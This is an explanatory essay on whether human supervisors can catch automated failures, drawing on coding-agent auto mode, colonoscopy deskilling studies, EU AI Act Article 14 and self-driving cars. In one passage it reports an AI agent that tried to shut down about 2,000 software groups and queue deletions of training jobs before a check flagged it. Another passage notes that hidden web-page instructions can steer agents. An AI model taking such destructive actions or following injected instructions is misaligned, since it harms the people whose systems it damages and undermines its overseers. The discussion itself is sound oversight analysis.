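New sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have run in auto mode by default since August 2026. Nuro, which removed its operators from Lucid robotaxis, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight and leave finished changes for review in the morning. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed, but goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams.

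People in this arrangement review less, and later. That may be a better use of their attention, but an automated check now does much of the supervising, and someone has to monitor how well it works. The AI safety company Apollo Research tested it with adversarial synthetic examples and helped reduce its miss rate from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

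### Doctors without their AI assistant

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

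Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked how this rate changes when doctors who regularly use AI work without it. They studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then had it switch on automatically on some days and off on others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

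Before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Workload is the most worrying alternative explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took.

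The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after. That is somewhat reassuring, but advanced adenomas are rare enough that the data can't rule out a rise or fall of nearly half.

With AI, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a higher rate than without it in the same months but a lower one than before AI was introduced. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the figures don't really support one expert's comment to the Science Media Centre that the study indicated AI still finds more cancers overall.

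A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), produced a different result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. After they stopped using it, their rate was 36.3%, but this was no better than their starting rate once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

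The trial is evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors. It doesn't refute the Polish result, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the tool. But people whose job is to supervise an AI system keep using it, like the doctors in Poland.

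The evidence on training is limited but more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had learned with AI later performed better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study and treats it as an early signal, which seems right.

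These researchers measured a skill that supervising the AI depends on, but not how often doctors catch what the AI misses, which is the supervisor's real job. Doctors also get much worse feedback than vehicle operators, who may feel the impact a second after missing a failure. A doctor who misses an adenoma may not find out for years, if ever.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include software for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Ordinary coding agents usually fall outside this category, and cars mostly come under separate vehicle law.

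Developers have to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
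- ignore, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police, border and asylum work. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and enough support.

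These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It took effect six days before the original start date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The lawmakers' reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

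Systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt until their developers significantly change the design. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The new law also no longer requires organisations to ensure that employees know enough about AI, only to take measures to support this.

### Whether naming an overseer is enough

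Article 14 covers some of the five conditions much better than others. An organisation could appoint a competent person, train them and give them a stop button, and still not know whether they catch anything.

| Condition | What the law requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failure | People can monitor the system and interpret its output | Wrong output that looks normal |
| Time to respond | A way to stop the system safely | How many cases one person has to handle, and how fast |
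| Skill and authority | Competence, training, authority and the power to override | Whether skill lasts after months of relying on the system |
| Sustained attention | Awareness of automation bias | What to do when failures are rare |
| Checks on the supervisor | Nothing specific in Article 14 | How many failures the supervisor misses |

The rule on automation bias is welcome but probably weak. Mackworth's volunteers did no better when he warned them to expect more signals, and Uber's operators knew they were supposed to watch the road. Awareness might help more if it led to shorter shifts or fewer cases per person, but the article doesn't require either.

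The requirement for two people is stronger, as long as their mistakes are independent. If each misses one wrong match in five, only one in 25 will get past both. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph, beside the same high-confidence match from the software, may well make the same mistake.

Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic research institute ZEW, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all. He points out that people don't always judge an AI system's decisions well, partly because they often can't tell how it reached them.

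Article 14 does require that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". Regulators could interpret that word as requiring evidence from a company, such as the share of planted errors its overseers catch, and the technical standards could require this too. If neither does, a company may be able to comply by naming someone who is no better at the job than the testers who approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

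### Where the comparison with cars fails

A coding agent that asks before it acts gives its supervisor time to think for ten minutes, look something up or ask a colleague. A test operator doesn't have that time, because the car doesn't wait for permission. Software engineers can also test a change before using it and often reverse it afterwards, but a test operator can't reverse a collision.

A user who is asked to approve a system's commands may get far too many requests to think about each one. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and the user spends ten seconds reading each, they will read for about 28 hours, on average, to reach a dangerous one. A human driver has to watch the road anyway, so watching for the software's mistakes takes less extra effort.

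An operator sees the same road as the car and can recognize a pedestrian without special training. But when a learning system runs commands on a computer, even an expert can find a command hard to judge, because its effect depends on things that don't appear in it. Sending code to a company's private repository is routine, while sending the same code to a public one is a leak, and the two commands may look almost identical.

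Some of these actions also affect far more than a single car can. In one incident at Anthropic, the agent tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 groups of running software and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran. A user who had clicked "approve" by habit could not have stopped them a second later, as a vehicle operator can by braking.

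Someone may also be trying to deceive the supervisor. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads, and has a strong incentive to make the resulting action look ordinary. Test operators occasionally meet a driver who deliberately cuts in front of them, but hazards such as fog and low sun don't change in response to what the operator has learned to notice.

Colonoscopy also differs in that the doctor does the examination while the AI points things out, so the doctor has something to do throughout. In the flight-simulator experiments, people given other tasks became worse at monitoring the automation, but a doctor's other task is to look at the same picture as the AI. Adenomas are common, so rarity can't explain why the Polish doctors found fewer. If AI was the cause, they may have got used to relying on it to spot adenomas.

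The lessons from self-driving cars apply best where the supervisor mostly waits for a reliable machine to fail. They apply less well to a programmer who carefully reads a finished change before accepting it, because that is closer to editing than to supervising.

### Keeping imperfect supervisors

A poor supervisor is often better than none. If an agent would take 100 harmful actions on its own, a person who catches 13.6% of them prevents about 14, and one who catches half prevents 50. Catching half would be a valuable safeguard for most systems. People also have information that an automated check lacks, such as whether they wanted a file deleted. Engineers can use their corrections to improve the next version, as they do with operators' takeovers in self-driving cars.

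The case against human oversight is that companies accept less reliable software when they think a person will catch the mistakes. Uber suppressed emergency braking in its software partly because an operator was there to brake. If a supervisor catches 13.6% of failures, the benefit is gone once the company accepts software that fails 16% more often because the supervisor is there. If the supervisor catches half, the failure rate would have to double to cancel the benefit. The supervisor may also take the blame, as Vasquez did, which gives the company less reason to fix the software.

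These arguments are compatible, because a company can keep supervisors while relying on them only for what they have been shown to catch. Testing what they catch is fairly easy in software. Showing a programmer a fake dangerous request during ordinary work endangers nobody, unlike planting a fault in a car on a public road. A company shouldn't run such tests too often, or people may start to assume that a real request is a drill.

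Hospitals can't plant adenomas in patients, but they could keep some days free of AI, as the Polish centres did, and track detection rates. If AI helps doctors find more adenomas, patients on those days would lose that benefit. Patients of the experienced doctors in Norway would lose little, because those doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it.
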